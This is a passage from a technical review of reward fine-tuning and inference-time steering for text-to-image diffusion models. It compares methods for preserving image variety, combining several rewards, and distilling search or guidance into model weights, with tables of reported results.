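| RL, 200 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RL, 600 steps | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| RL, 2,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

At the same reward, best-of-16 keeps images only slightly more varied than RL does. Its distance is 0.48 at a reward of 0.62, compared with 0.45 for RL, interpolated between the first two checkpoints. The final RL model's distance is much lower, at 0.30, but that comparison doesn't match rewards. These results can't rank the methods above 0.62, because the search was not run at a larger n.

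Comparing the variety of the two methods' images requires using the same prompts and the same number of returned images for both. Producing 40 independent best-of-16 images for a prompt takes 640 draws. With a pass/fail reward, one can limit the comparison to images that pass, as Bhatnagar did.

### Letting the base model start

Jena and colleagues drew such curves for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, which they fine-tuned by backpropagating PickScore or HPSv2 through the last sampling step. They compared three ways to limit the loss of variety. One was a KL penalty, which needs a new training run of 32 H100-hours for every strength. The second was to scale down the trained adapter, which needs no retraining. The third was their own proposal, annealed importance guidance (AIG), which mixes the base and tuned models while sampling:

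s = γ(t)·s_base + [1 − γ(t)]·s_tuned.

Here, s is the score that drives each denoising step, and γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the base model sets the composition before the tuned model takes over for the details. Users can change γ without retraining, but they have to keep both models and call both at every step that mixes them.

Jena and colleagues measured variety on 50 generated images for each of 40 prompts. They used recall and a spectral distance, Σ(λᵢ − λᵢ′)², where λᵢ and λᵢ′ are the eigenvalues of the two models' feature covariances. This distance compares how widely the images spread and ignores a shift in their average style, which recall penalizes even if the new images are just as varied.

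AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and variety in the paper's tests. Scaling the adapter came close on Fréchet inception distance but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people also preferred AIG for variety and quality, but the study compared it only with the tuned model without regularization.

AIG suits rewards for appearance better than rewards for layout because it uses the base model for the early steps. In Bhatnagar's model-switching test, RL's largest gains came mostly from those steps, so AIG would probably lose much of those gains.

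### Training for variety: DRIFT and iADD

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues propose DRIFT, which makes three changes to GRPO:

1. Generate twice as many images as needed and train on the half that lie closest together in DreamSim distance. This removes outliers whose rewards would pull the model strongly in one direction.
2. Add noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early steps.
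3. Give each image a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, with an upper limit so that broken images don't earn too much.

The next table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, rescaled from 0 to 1. CADS adds noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling and requires no training. DiverseGRPO is another RL method designed to preserve variety.

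| Method | Reward | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| CADS | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 75.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 42.6 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 44.0 |

DRIFT beats the other RL methods on both reward and variety here, so ranking it first doesn't require comparing the methods at equal reward. However, it recovers only about a third of the DreamSim distance that plain GRPO lost. The other two variety measures are fairer evidence, because DreamSim also served as the training bonus. DRIFT's lead on those two measures is less consistent across the other settings. With HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, DiverseGRPO had a Vendi score of 48.7, compared with 45.9 for DRIFT.

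The baselines may also have had room to improve, since plain GRPO optimizes only the reward but ended with less of it than DRIFT. The Vendi scores must pool images from several prompts, because each prompt had only 40 images and the score can't exceed the number of images. The scores therefore mix variety within a prompt with variety across prompts.

DRIFT's bonus changes the training objective, which is presumably why it helps. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged, but the standard theorem requires the bonus function to be zero at the end of a run, whereas DRIFT's is the finished image's distance from its group. If the optimal model were unchanged, unpenalized training would still have a collapsed model as its optimum.

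iADD is a modification of DDPO, and it disagrees with AIG about the early steps. Neupane and colleagues argue that training should change them, because they have the most influence on the final image. iADD begins by updating a few early steps and gradually adds more. It also branches promising trajectories and drops weak ones, as FK steering does, but only during training.

Two propositions support this schedule. The first is that updates spread over the whole run move the final image further than the same number of late updates. This helps raise the reward, but it does not show that the images stay varied, since they could all move to the same place. The second is that updating only a few steps squeezes the model's outputs together less than updating every step. Both propositions rest on simplifying assumptions, which the paper acknowledges.

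In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, iADD had a higher CLIP score than DDPO and another RL method, B²-DiffuRL, at any given level of diversity. The comparison of rare and common prompts holds the Inception Score equal. This score rises when a classifier recognizes each image confidently and the set spans many classes. It is a poor check on variety for one prompt, because forty nearly identical images of a dog washing dishes would barely lower it if the other prompts supplied other classes.

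## Combining several rewards

Users often want several things from one image. A poster, for example, needs correct lettering and should also look attractive. With two rewards, the tilted target is proportional to

p(x) exp(λ₁r₁(x) + λ₂r₂(x)),

where each reward has its own tilt strength.

Steering can weight the rewards differently for each request. Best-of-n picks the image with the highest weighted sum of scores, gradient guidance adds the weighted gradients, and FK steering uses the weighted sum in its potentials. If a best-of-n service keeps its candidates and their scores, it can re-rank them when a user changes the weights, without generating new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning fixes the reward weights during training, so developers have looked for ways to combine models after training them.

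### Putting rewards on the same scale

Equal weights don't give two rewards equal influence, because the reward whose scores are more spread out has more effect on the tilt. HPS scores vary very little. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, training a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPS raised the average score only from 0.286 to 0.299, yet the tuned model's image scored higher on HPS for 88% of prompts. By contrast, ImageReward scores for a single prompt can easily differ by several tenths.

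Suppose image A scores 1.2 on ImageReward and 0.27 on HPS, while image B scores 1.0 and 0.30. With λ = 10 for both rewards, the tilt favours A by a factor of exp(2 − 0.3), or about 5.5. But if the base model's scores for this prompt have standard deviations of 0.5 on ImageReward and 0.01 on HPS, A leads by 0.4 standard deviations on ImageReward and B leads by 3 on HPS, so B's lead is the more unusual one. With each reward normalized by its standard deviation and λ = 1 for both, the tilt favours B by a factor of exp(3 − 0.4), or about 13.

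Rewards have to be normalized before they are added. GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation within the group, but by then the reward with the larger spread dominates the sum. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026) rescale VILA, an aesthetic score r between 0 and 1, to 4r − 2, which quadruples its influence. They also subtract 19 from PickScore to match the other rewards' scale, but a constant shift doesn't change the tilted target distribution.

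For gradient guidance, a developer can divide each reward's gradient by its length before adding the gradients together, as Cheng and colleagues do in one of their baselines. Both rewards then contribute equally to the update, even when one of them can barely increase any further.

Ranking images avoids the problem of rewards having different units. GARDO, for example, uses the share of the batch that an image beats. Another method, non-dominated sorting, discards an image only if some other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The remaining images form the Pareto front. In the example above, neither A nor B dominates the other, so both stay. Rankings ignore the size of a difference, and with many rewards most images may end up on the front, leaving little basis for choosing among them.

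### Changing the weights during sampling

The best weights can also depend on the denoising step. Early on, the predicted image is too blurred for a preference score to reflect its content. *DyMO* (Xie and Gong, 2024) therefore starts with an objective based on the generator's attention maps. These maps show which parts of the image respond to each word of the prompt.

A language model first lists the prompt's objects and their attributes. The early objective then makes the maps of an object and its attributes overlap, and separates the maps of different objects. For "a red apple and a purple backpack", it pulls "red" towards the apple and pushes the apple and backpack apart. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, this objective acts alone down to step 800 and a preference score acts alone below step 500. In between, the attention objective has weight

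1 − exp(−k × relative change in the predicted image),

so the preference score takes over as the prediction settles. DyMO also adds noise back and repeats a step, more often when the gradient is large.

Xie and Gong report that DyMO outperformed both trained and training-free methods on several base models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It needs no reward fine-tuning, but each guided step backpropagates through the generator, and the repeated steps add more computation. DyMO also assumes that every object occupies its own place, which looks wrong for prompts such as "a cat wearing a hat". Because it rescales only the combined gradient, one objective can still dominate in the middle steps.

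### Averaging weights, averaging outputs and sampling the joint target

A developer who wants to train for two rewards can run RL once on a weighted sum of them. This trains the model toward the joint target, though training errors can make it miss. The fine-tuned model runs as fast as the base model, but each new set of reward weights requires another training run.

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid a new training run for each weighting of the rewards. The developer tunes one model per reward from the same base and then averages their weights, θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. Any choice of w gives a single network the same size as the base. Diffusion Blend keeps the tuned models separate and averages their outputs at every denoising step, v = w₁v₁(xₜ) + w₂v₂(xₜ), with weights that add up to one.

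Averaging the weights of two tuned models can give a different image from averaging their outputs, because a network's output does not change linearly with its weights. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a·b, where a = b = 1 in the base model. Tuning on one reward raises a to 3, and tuning on the other raises b to 3, so each tuned model triples the input. The average of their outputs is also three times the input, but averaging the weights gives a = b = 2, which multiplies the input by four. If each model's tuning had raised its weight only to 1.1, averaging outputs would multiply the input by 1.1 and averaging weights would multiply it by 1.1025. Weight averaging is therefore safest when tuning has changed the weights only slightly.

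With LoRA adapters, the method of averaging matters too. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equally keeps half of each update. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplying the results, keeps only a quarter of each update and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither training run produced.

Output mixing doesn't sample the joint target either. The exact correction for that target is ∇ log E[exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂) | xₜ], but mixing adds corrections that each model learned for one reward. Suppose two noisy states are equally likely. Half the final images from state A are legible but ugly, and the other half are attractive but garbled. Half the final images from state B are both legible and attractive, and the other half are neither. Each quality is worth one point.

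With λ₁ = λ₂ = 3, the expected exponentiated reward is e³ ≈ 20 from state A and (e⁶ + 1)/2 ≈ 202 from state B, so the joint target favours B by a factor of about ten. But half the images from each state are legible and half are attractive, so a model tuned on only one of these rewards would pass through A and B equally often. A mixture of two models, each tuned on one reward, would do the same.

Cheng and colleagues justify mixing by replacing log E[exp(λr)] with the average λE[r], which is linear in the reward. They show that the error is small when the noisy image largely determines the final reward, as it does late in sampling, but can be large when the tilt is strong.

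Mixing m models takes m model calls per step. Cheng and colleagues propose a variant that takes only one, by picking a single adapter at random at each step with probability equal to its weight. They prove that with infinitely small steps, this gives the same distribution of images as mixing. It would be a poor fit for a four-step generator, since with two equally weighted adapters, one image in eight would use the same adapter throughout.

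| Method | What the server keeps | Model calls per step | To change the weights | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with k particles | Base model and reward models | k | Change λ₁ and λ₂ | Estimate of the final reward |
| RL on a weighted sum | One tuned model | 1 | Train again | Imperfect training |
| Rewarded soup | One merged model, or m adapters | 1 | Merge again | Outputs change linearly with weights |
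| Output mixing | Base model and m adapters | m | Change w | Separate corrections add up |
| Random adapter at each step | Base model and m adapters | 1 | Change w | As for mixing, plus a finite number of steps |

### How well output mixing works

Cheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPOK on 25 prompts about coloured objects, once for ImageReward and once for VILA, and tested the combinations on 1,000 similar prompts. The table shows results for equal weights, and the third column is the average of the first two. CoDe is a search method that draws 20 candidates every few steps and keeps the one with the best predicted reward.

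| Method | ImageReward | VILA (rescaled) | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 5.5 |
| RL on the weighted sum | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.5 |
| Output mixing | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 11.1 |
| Random adapter at each step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 5.6 |
| Rewarded soup | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 5.5 |
| CoDe | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 185 |
| Reward-gradient guidance | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 122 |

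Output mixing matched the model trained for these weights, and the random variant came close with almost no extra computation per image. With a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward, CoDe had a slightly higher weighted reward than mixing (0.31 versus 0.29), but it took 17 times as long. The methods optimized these same rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the images.

Rewarded soup did badly here, and it got worse as Cheng and colleagues added compressibility and PickScore as third and fourth rewards. Its average gain over the base model fell from 0.14 with two rewards to 0.05 with four, while output mixing's gain fell only from 0.46 to 0.41. In a test on SDXL with a single prompt, the equal-weight soup scored 0.27 on VILA, below both of the models it averaged (0.70 and 0.42). The paper defines the soup only as an average of network parameters. If the code averaged the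 adapters' thin matrices separately, that could explain part of the weakness.

When rewards conflict strongly, mixing can be worse than using a single tuned model. Cheng and colleagues paired VILA with a reward for small JPEG files, which favours smooth images with little detail. With a weight of 0.8 on file size, the mixture scored 1.35 on that reward and −0.18 on VILA, for a weighted reward of about 1.04. The paper's table gives 0.88, which doesn't match its scores. The model tuned only for file size scored 1.52 on file size and −0.40 on VILA, for a weighted reward of about 1.14. The mixture may still be closer to the base model, which the penalized objective also counts.

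### Setting the tilt strength after training

If one of the two mixed models is the base model, the same formula controls the strength of a single reward. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, use

v = (1 − w)·v_base + w·v_tuned.

For w between 0 and 1, this mixes the models as annealed importance guidance does, but with the same weight at every step. Above 1, the formula extrapolates, as classifier-free guidance does. If the tuned model samples exactly from p·exp(λr), then

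p¹⁻ʷ · (p·exp(λr))ʷ = p·exp(wλr),

so w multiplies the tilt strength. Every step calls both models, whereas scaling an adapter, the corresponding change in weight space, needs one call.

The equation describes finished images. At intermediate noise levels, mixing the two scores does not generally give the score of the noised target. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which classifier-free guidance also has. They also point out that GRPO's optimum is not exactly the tilted distribution. Models trained without a KL penalty, such as DDPO's, have no λ to multiply, but w can still strengthen or weaken the effect of training.

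The first two rows of the next table use Flow-GRPO models based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the last uses a DDPO model trained to make images hard to compress.

| Measure | Base, w = 0 | Tuned, w = 1 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.644 | 0.932 | 0.944 at w = 1.4 |
| Text accuracy | 0.543 | 0.886 | 0.930 at w = 2.8 |
| Compression ratio | – | 1.35 | 1.43 at w = 1.6 |

Extrapolation added little on GenEval, where the tuned model was already near the top. Text accuracy improved more, but the aesthetic score fell steadily, from 5.40 for the base model to 5.20 at w = 1 and 5.00 at w = 2.8. At w = 3, the compression ratio dropped back to 1.37. For a model tuned for PickScore, raising w to 2.2 increased PickScore but left ImageReward at about 1.4. Raising w can therefore cause the same overoptimization as longer training, so developers should use a held-out reward to choose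 w.

The formula extends to several rewards. For two, it is v_base + w₁(v₁ − v_base) + w₂(v₂ − v_base), which takes three model calls per step. The weights need not add up to one, so a user can strengthen both rewards at once.

### MapReduce LoRA: merging during training

A rewarded soup merges models only after each has finished training, when they may be far apart. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, merge them repeatedly:

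1. Train one adapter per reward for a limited number of steps, in parallel.
2. Average the adapters, using weights that the developer chooses.
3. Add the result to the base model and start again from there.

The experiments used the three Flow-GRPO rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with four merges. "Mixed prompts" is joint RL on the prompts from all three tasks, and "mixed prompts and rewards" also combines the rewards.

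| Training | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| GenEval only | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.65 |
| PickScore only | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 |
| Text only | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Joint RL, mixed prompts | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |
| Joint RL, mixed prompts and rewards | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.64 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |

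Joint RL on mixed prompts slightly beat MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and lettering, but it achieved 18% of the PickScore gain from training on PickScore alone, compared with 49% for MapReduce LoRA. Chen and colleagues observed that other rewards, such as lettering, often dominated PickScore during joint training.

Joint RL with mixed rewards barely changed Stable Diffusion 3.5, but on FLUX.1-dev it reached 0.88 on GenEval and 0.95 on lettering. Its failure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 may therefore come from the training settings. On FLUX.1-dev, MapReduce LoRA scored slightly higher than both joint runs on all three rewards, with 0.89 on GenEval, 0.96 on lettering and 22.95 on the third reward.

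Merging more often improved results even when the total number of training steps stayed the same. Ten merges instead of one raised GenEval by 12% and text accuracy by 11%, and four merges gave most of that gain. Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that repeated merging converges to an optimum of the average reward, but they overlook that each adapter's last update uses the gradient at its own weights, not at the merged weights. Repeated merging can therefore settle somewhat away from that optimum, and shorter rounds between merges reduce the difference.

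MapReduce LoRA trains a special token for each reward, which users can append to the prompt for control after training. Adding the tokens raised its results to 0.92, 22.78 and 0.94 without extra model calls. The tokens were much less stable on FLUX.1-dev, where text and image share the same layers, so changing a token disturbs both.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Suppose the base model generates three kinds of image equally often. One scores 1 for lettering and 0 for looks, another scores 0 for lettering and 1 for looks, and a balanced kind scores 0.4 on both. No weighted sum ranks the balanced kind highest. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the balanced kind scores 0.4, while at least one of the other two scores 0.5 or more. With equal weights and λ = 10, the tilted distribution produces the balanced kind 16% of the time, and a stronger tilt makes it rarer.

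This problem doesn't show up in average scores. A generator that alternates between the two extremes averages 0.5 on both rewards, which beats the balanced image's 0.4, but every image it produces fails on one of them. If only the averages matter, weighted sums are enough. Any two output distributions can be mixed in any proportion, so the achievable averages form a convex set. Every best trade-off between average rewards and KL is therefore optimal for some choice of weights, provided the model can represent the necessary distribution.

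A user who needs both qualities in the same picture should change the reward formula. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores and λ = 10, balanced images make up 96% of the output. The user could also reject any image whose lettering scores below a threshold and rank the rest by looks. Best-of-n and online RL can use either rule directly. Rewarded soups and output mixing can't, because they only combine models trained on the rewards separately.

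*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* replaces the weighted sum with a separate target for each prompt. It generates 50 images per prompt and finds the Pareto front of their scores. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards the front by backpropagating through the last two sampling steps. Optimal transport matches these images to points on the front in the way that minimizes the total squared distance. In a later stage, each image's targets are the newly generated images that dominate it. An image scoring 0.3 on both rewards in the example above would move towards the balanced kind, since neither extreme dominates it. The scaling of the rewards still matters because it changes the squared distances, though it doesn't affect which images dominate others.

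The paper uses four training rewards: CLIP, HPS and two newer models, ICT and HP. The rewards conflict in practice. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised CLIP by 7% and ICT by 6% but lowered HPS by 3% and HP by 4%. A vision-language model checks sample images during training, and the method drops a reward when the images start to look damaged. This left only ICT and HP. The table shows how often a tuned model's image beat the base model's on both remaining rewards, and on all four.

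| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four |
|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% |
| Best of four weighted sums | 29.5% | 13.4% |
| Best of four rewarded soups | 27.0% | 11.2% |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 48.0% | 17.1% |

Even the best method improved all four scores for only about one prompt in six, and its images scored lower than the base model's on CLIP more often than higher. The first column also favours this method, because it finished training on the two rewards in that column, while the weighted sums kept training on all four.

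Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They chose the Pareto-guided model's image 80% of the time against a weighted sum, 74% against an equal-weight soup and 61% against the model trained on HP alone. The much smaller margin over HP alone suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from dropping the weaker rewards.

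## Distilling search and guidance into the weights

Search at inference time has to be repeated for every request, whereas distillation does that work once, during training. A slow sampler, called the teacher, produces images or denoising steps, and a network called the student learns to reproduce them. The student is usually a copy of the generator, so it can produce an image with about as much compute as one plain sample.

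### Distilled classifier-free guidance

The first steering method to be distilled on a large scale was classifier-free guidance, which runs the model twice at every step. In 2022, Meng and colleagues trained a student model to output the guided result in a single pass. The student takes the guidance strength w as an input and is trained on many values of w, so users can still adjust it. In a second stage, they trained the student to cover two teacher steps in one, and repeating this stage cut sampling to as few as one to four steps.

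Guidance is easy to distill because the teacher's output is a fixed function of the noisy image, the time, the prompt and the guidance scale w, so a student can learn it by plain regression, without a reward.

Distilled guidance is now common among open models. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance strength as an input and makes one model call per step, instead of the two that standard guidance needs. Kim and Lee note in *ProxySearch* (2026) that most major generators now come with a few-step companion, such as FLUX-schnell or SDXL-Turbo. These companions don't need the second call either. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still does, so DiffusionNFT's guidance-free version of it takes about half as long per image.

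Users lose the ability to give a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid, if the student learned only from the empty prompt. With two passes, they can replace the empty prompt with a negative one, but the student has no input for it.

### Best-of-n as a teacher

A developer can distil best-of-n by running it on many prompts and fine-tuning the generator on the highest-scoring images with its ordinary pretraining loss. GORS, a similar method that roughly matched best-of-n's gains on colour and texture, fine-tunes on generated images that score above a threshold and gives better ones more weight. For language models, Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method trains on both the best and the worst of the n outputs.

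A perfect student would match the best-of-n distribution exactly, so one of its images would be as good as the best of n from the base model. Repeating the process compounds the effect. The best of four images from a student that already matches best-of-4 is equivalent to the best of 16 from the base model, and a third round reaches best-of-64. Each stored winner still takes only four draws. (QUPO has a different purpose, since it trains a model from which users will still draw several images.)

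The picker's errors compound in the same way. Suppose 1% of base images have a flaw that makes the picker always rank them first. Best-of-16 then returns a flawed image 15% of the time, and so does a student that matches it perfectly. A second round of best-of-16, applied to the student's images, raises the share to 92%.

### Noise Hypernetworks

*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) replaces the 50 rounds of ReNO's noise search with one call to a trained network. The network f takes the starting noise z and the prompt and returns a correction to the noise. The frozen generator g then produces the image g(z + f(z)).

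All of a one-step generator's randomness is in the starting noise, so tilting the noise distribution by exp(λ r(g(z))) produces exactly the tilted distribution of images. Training therefore needs a KL penalty only on the noise, where the base distribution is a known Gaussian. The divergence between the images can't be larger than the divergence between the noises that produced them.

For a correction f with a matrix of derivatives J, the KL divergence of the corrected noise from the Gaussian is

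E[½‖f(z)‖² + Tr J − log|det(I + J)|].

The last two terms take too much computation, so Eyring and colleagues drop them and minimize the average of

½‖f(z)‖² − λ r(g(z + f(z))),

with λ = 1 in their experiments. They prove that the dropped part is at most d(−log(1 − L) − L), where d is the number of noise values and L < 1 limits how fast f can change as z changes. SD-Turbo has 16,384 noise values. The bound is then 0.8 nats for L = 0.01 but 88 nats for L = 0.1, and training does not enforce any limit on L.

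The dropped terms also matter for variety, because they penalize a network that pushes different noises closer together. For example, the correction f(z) = −z/2 halves every noise value. Its true KL is 0.32 nats per value, but the simplified penalty is only 0.125. If f(z) = −z, every seed gives the same image and the true KL is infinite, but the simplified penalty is only 0.5 nats per value.

The hypernetwork reduced the variety of SANA-Sprint's images only modestly. Over 50 seeds for each GenEval prompt, the average LPIPS distance between images fell from 0.608 to 0.592, and their average DINOv2 similarity rose from 0.780 to 0.825.

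The network f is the generator itself with a LoRA adapter, so the server stores the large weights once and makes one extra call per image. Its final layer starts at zero, which leaves the noise unchanged when training begins. Training used about 70,000 prompts and ReNO's mixture of four rewards, which must be differentiable. It did not use ReNO's results, so the method is not strictly imitation. A related method, Golden Noise, does learn from pairs of ordinary and selected noise.

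The table shows GenEval scores, with the time per image in brackets.

| Generator | Alone | With hypernetwork | Best-of-50 | ReNO | Share of ReNO's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) | 57% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) | 45% |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) | 50% |

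(The paper's text gives 0.71 for FLUX-schnell with the hypernetwork.)

The hypernetwork keeps about half of ReNO's gain and runs 44 to 100 times as fast. On SANA-Sprint, it kept 70% of the gain in counting but only 25% of the gain in giving each object the right colour. The paper doesn't test best-of-4, which would take about 1.2 seconds on SANA-Sprint and might score similarly.

Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint's own weights on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 and produced visible artifacts. This comparison probably understates how well direct fine-tuning can work, because the run had no KL penalty and used the same learning rate as the hypernetwork. In a smaller experiment that rewarded red images, the learning rate for direct fine-tuning had to be cut to a tenth to keep the model from collapsing.

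The hypernetwork was trained on one-step images but also helped when SANA-Sprint used more steps. It raised the four-step score from 0.73 to 0.77, but the gain shrank to 0.01 at 32 steps.

### Imitating the ideal denoising step

A multi-step generator can learn from each of the teacher's steps as well as its finished images. Uehara and colleagues call this policy distillation. The teacher can be any steering method that approximates the tilted target, such as gradient guidance or a particle method. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model.

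Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, turn this into an algorithm called VIDD. The ideal teacher reweights the base model's possible next states by exp(λV), where V is the soft value. VIDD approximates V by the reward of the predicted clean sample and repeats these operations:

1. Generate trajectories, some with the pretrained model for variety and some with a recent copy of the student.
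2. From each state xₜ on a trajectory, draw a next state xₜ′ with the recent copy.
3. Give that step the weight exp(λ[V(xₜ′) − V(xₜ)]).
4. Update the student to make the steps more likely in proportion to their weights.
5. Every K updates, replace the copy with the current student.

Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 0.3 and two possible next states have values of 0.5 and 0.2. At λ = 10, the steps to those states have weights of 7.4 and 0.37, so the better step counts 20 times as much. The rule needs no gradient of the reward.

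Operation 4 minimizes KL(teacher‖student), whereas RL with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher perfectly. If the teacher produces two kinds of image equally often and the student produces only one, KL(student‖teacher) is 0.69 nats, but KL(teacher‖student) is infinite. Distillation therefore strongly penalizes dropping any kind of image the teacher produces, but it can't preserve kinds that the teacher never produced.

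Operation 5 changes the target because each replacement makes the student the new base model. After m perfect rounds, the result would be p·exp(mλr) instead of p·exp(λr), so the tilt gets stronger with each round.

Su and colleagues tested VIDD on proteins, small molecules and DNA, where many rewards come from simulators and have no gradient. Their experiments don't show how well VIDD works on images.

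### DAV: search, distil and search again

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image generation. Its method, DAV, alternates between search and distillation. During search, it draws several candidate next states at each denoising step, using the reward's gradient if there is one, and picks among them at random with weights that favour high estimated rewards. It discounts the estimates at early steps, when the predicted image is still blurry. During distillation, the student learns to make every step of the selected trajectories more likely. The next search starts from the updated student.

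Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to increase the aesthetic score on 40 simple animal prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs. TDPO is an RL method designed to limit overoptimization, and DAV-KL adds a penalty for diverging from the original model. The last column shows the average LPIPS distance over all images.

| Method | Search when sampling | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
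|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | No | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | No | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT | No | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | No | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | No | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS | Yes | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV | Yes | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | Yes | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DAV beats the other three fine-tuning methods in all three columns. ImageReward is the fairest column for comparison because none of the methods optimized it. DAV's single images also have a higher aesthetic score than images from DAS, which searches on every request, but they are less varied and score slightly lower on ImageReward. Repeated distillation can therefore raise the optimized reward above what a search from the base model achieves, though with less variety.

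An aesthetic score above 8 may not mean better images, since direct noise optimization reached 9.04 with images that GPT-4o judged worse than ordinary ones. DAV's steady ImageReward suggests that it avoided the most severe form of this problem. The other fine-tuning methods date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how DAV compares with newer methods such as Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT.

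The researchers also tried searching from the original model in every round while the student trained on the results, and the student's aesthetic score did not rise. A fixed teacher should limit the student to roughly the teacher's level, but one would still expect some improvement, so the search in this test may have been too weak to teach much. Replacing the search with reweighting ordinary samples by their exponentiated reward also failed.

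DAV's main drawback is that searching slows training. It also relies on the predicted clean image to estimate rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest using a distilled few-step model to improve this prediction at high noise.

### Hybrids that keep some work for sampling time

HyperAlign's second network generates new adapter weights for each input, so the correction can differ between a portrait and a street scene. The developer can't merge the adapter into the generator in advance because it doesn't exist until the request arrives, so the second network has to run at inference time.

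*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* lets developers train a small model and apply what it learned to a large one. At each step, its method AlignGraft uses the velocity

v = v_large + w·(v_small,tuned − v_small).

If the small model's training reached its tilted target, the ratio of its tuned to its untuned distribution is proportional to exp(λr). Multiplying the large model's distribution by this ratio to the power w tilts it by wλ without evaluating the reward. The formula is approximate during sampling because the small pair's correction reflects the images the small model would have made from the current noise. All three models must share a latent space and a noising process.

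The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) and its public Flow-GRPO versions to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion). The HPS row uses a pair trained on PickScore, and the other rows use a pair trained on GenEval.

| Measure | Small | Small, tuned | Large | Large with AlignGraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
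| Position | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| HPS | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |

The large model improved as much on positions as the small model had, without being trained. But the tuned small model alone still has the higher GenEval score, so a user who cares only about layout would do better to run that model, which needs about a fifth of the computation, judging by parameter counts. AlignGraft is more useful when the large model draws better pictures in other respects, as the HPS row suggests.

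Two extra calls to a 2.5-billion-parameter model add about 60% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter one, though the paper describes this overhead as small. In another test, a tuned version of FLUX.1-dev steered FLUX.1-Krea, which roughly triples the computation because the two models are the same size. That transfer kept 70% of the HPS gain.

The reward's errors transfer too. Scores for most rewards peaked at a moderate w and then fell. At high w, the PickScore pair produced gaudy colours and the GenEval pair put objects on plain white backgrounds.

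### What the student loses

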